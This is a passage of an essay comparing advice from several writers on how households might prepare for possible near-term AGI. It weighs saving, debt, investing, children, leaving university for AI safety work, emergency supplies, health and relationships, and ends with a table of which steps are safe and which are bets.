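John-Clark Levin, who studies the path to superhuman AI, leans towards spending over saving. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), he tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now. He reasons that if AGI goes well, they will be so much richer that the money will matter less, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually get more out of a dollar today than after 2050. His advice depends on his forecast, which gives AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and more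 than 80% before 2037.

One reader replied that people should save more, because AI may make their labour nearly worthless. Levin answered that most people don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, though he supports keeping an emergency fund. The reader pointed out that saving even a few years' living costs would be better than saving nothing.

They disagree mainly about how governments would treat people without jobs after AGI. Private savings will hardly matter if governments share the wealth generously, but if they don't, people may have little besides savings to live on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, Todd discussed owning land and choosing a citizenship as well as saving. Citizenship could matter because a country with no large AI companies to tax might be able to afford much less support.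 But few people can change citizenship easily, and land prices could fall for ordinary reasons.

Mowshowitz advises against taking on debt, except for a mortgage, even for people who don't expect to be around to repay it. Someone with a loan due in 2033 must either prepare to repay it, and so gain little from borrowing, or risk financial ruin if 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year. At 8% interest, an unpaid debt doubles in about nine years. Even people who are confident that AGI is coming can get the date wrong, and their payments might fall due just before it arrives.

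He also opposes investing in AI companies that are short of money, because extra funding helps them build dangerous systems faster. He made an exception in 2023 for large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which already had as much cash as they needed. Investors who don't share his fears still have reason to be cautious, because AI shares could crash even if the technology succeeds.

### Children

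Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should have them. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and he believes children give their parents hope and a reason to act. He makes exceptions for only a handful of people unusually well placed to reduce the danger. He wouldn't hide the risk from his own children, but he sees no use in telling a child that she might not grow up.

Some prospective parents are unsure whether it is fair to create a child who may die young in a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz's preference for a short life over none doesn't settle that for them. People have had children during wars and epidemics, but they usually expected that somebody would survive.

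Levin advises readers not to rush, because he expects better fertility medicine in the 2030s to make having a child in one's forties about as routine as having one in one's thirties is today. A woman who wants time to find the right partner may welcome this forecast, but it depends on predictions about both medicine and AI, and either could be wrong. If a 37-year-old waits for a treatment that doesn't arrive, she may not be able to have the child she wanted. It is safer for her to decide based on the medicine available now.

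### People who have made larger changes

Some people who expect AGI soon have changed their lives much more. In August 2025 the Atlantic reported that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had stopped paying into his pension because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason.

This can be rational. In the savings model above, someone who is 95% sure that a pension will be useless should save less than 1% of her income. But Soares thinks disaster is far more likely than most researchers do, so a reader who gives it a 10% chance has no reason to copy him.

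The same month, Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AI. One of them, Alice Blair, feared she might not live to graduate and went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Students like her have the best case for such a large change if they already have a useful job to go to, because they can contribute immediately and learn on the job. The case is much weaker for a student who leaves without an offer, particularly in a field that turns away so many applicants.

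A student who wants to leave university to work on AI safety can greatly reduce the risk by taking a leave of absence. If the university will hold her place for two years, she can try the work and go back if it doesn't suit her or AI progress slows. A student with one term left gains very little time by leaving and would probably do better to finish.

### Preparing for emergencies

Emergency preparation is useful in disasters where a household can still protect itself, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack on the power grid. People need no special supplies in an ordinary future, and even an expensive bunker wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence trying to kill everybody.

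Governments already give advice for crises like these. Sweden's, for example, asks households to be able to manage for a week without outside help. That means storing water, food that needs little cooking, essential medicines, a battery radio, and some cash in case card payments fail. Well-fitting masks would help in a pandemic. One writer who worries about AI suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then going back to work on preventing the disaster. That seems a sensible limit, because a household is much less likely to need a tenth week of stored food than the first.

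Levin also recommends copying irreplaceable files, such as family photographs, onto a drive kept disconnected from the internet. This costs almost nothing, and a cyberattack that wiped the cloud and the family computer couldn't reach the drive.

His health advice is also useful whether or not he is right about AI. He reasons that if AI leads to medicine that greatly extends life, a 35-year-old who dies on a motorcycle loses far more years than she expected to have left. Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44, so he recommends looking after one's mental health, not driving drunk or tired, and avoiding violent people. Relying on his prediction that most paralysed people who are middle-aged or younger will walk again is much riskier, and patients shouldn't turn down a treatment that works today because they expect a cure.

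The guides agree most in their advice about relationships. Levin recommends making friends, being someone others trust, and seeing more of elderly relatives, who may not live long enough to benefit from new medicine. Todd recommends having a network of people who can explain what is happening in AI. Greenberg, in *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI* (2026), suggests imagining that the next 18 months will bring as much progress as the last 18, and asking how that would change one's job. This is easier than choosing a date for AGI, and a person can repeat it every year.

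### Which steps are bets

The first five steps in the table are useful in most futures in which a person survives, and the other four in only some of them.

| Step | If AGI comes within a few years | If it takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Keep several months' living costs in savings | Pays the bills if a job disappears | Pays the bills in an ordinary recession |
| Look after health and friendships | Makes a difficult period easier | Makes life better anyway |
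| Store a week's supplies and offline backups | Helps in a cyberattack or pandemic | Helps in a flood or power cut |
| Take an employer's pension contribution | Money is usually available early, at a cost | Helps pay for retirement |
| Learn a useful skill while working | Pays off at once | Builds a career |
| Leave university for a safety job | Adds a year or more of work | May cost a degree |
| Borrow with no plan to repay | Pays off only if nobody collects the debt | Could lead to bankruptcy |
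| Delay children until medicine improves | Works only if the treatments arrive in time | May be too late |
| Put all one's savings into AI shares | Could bring a fortune or a large loss | Could lose heavily if the boom ends |

Betting on one date can still be a good choice. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* says it is a common mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. If a hundred safety researchers bet on different dates, some will be ready whenever AGI arrives, and everyone benefits from their work. A household can't spread its bets this way, because it can't draw on other people's pensions if its own bet fails. A person can therefore reasonably take a large risk on a research project while being cautious about savings, health and family.
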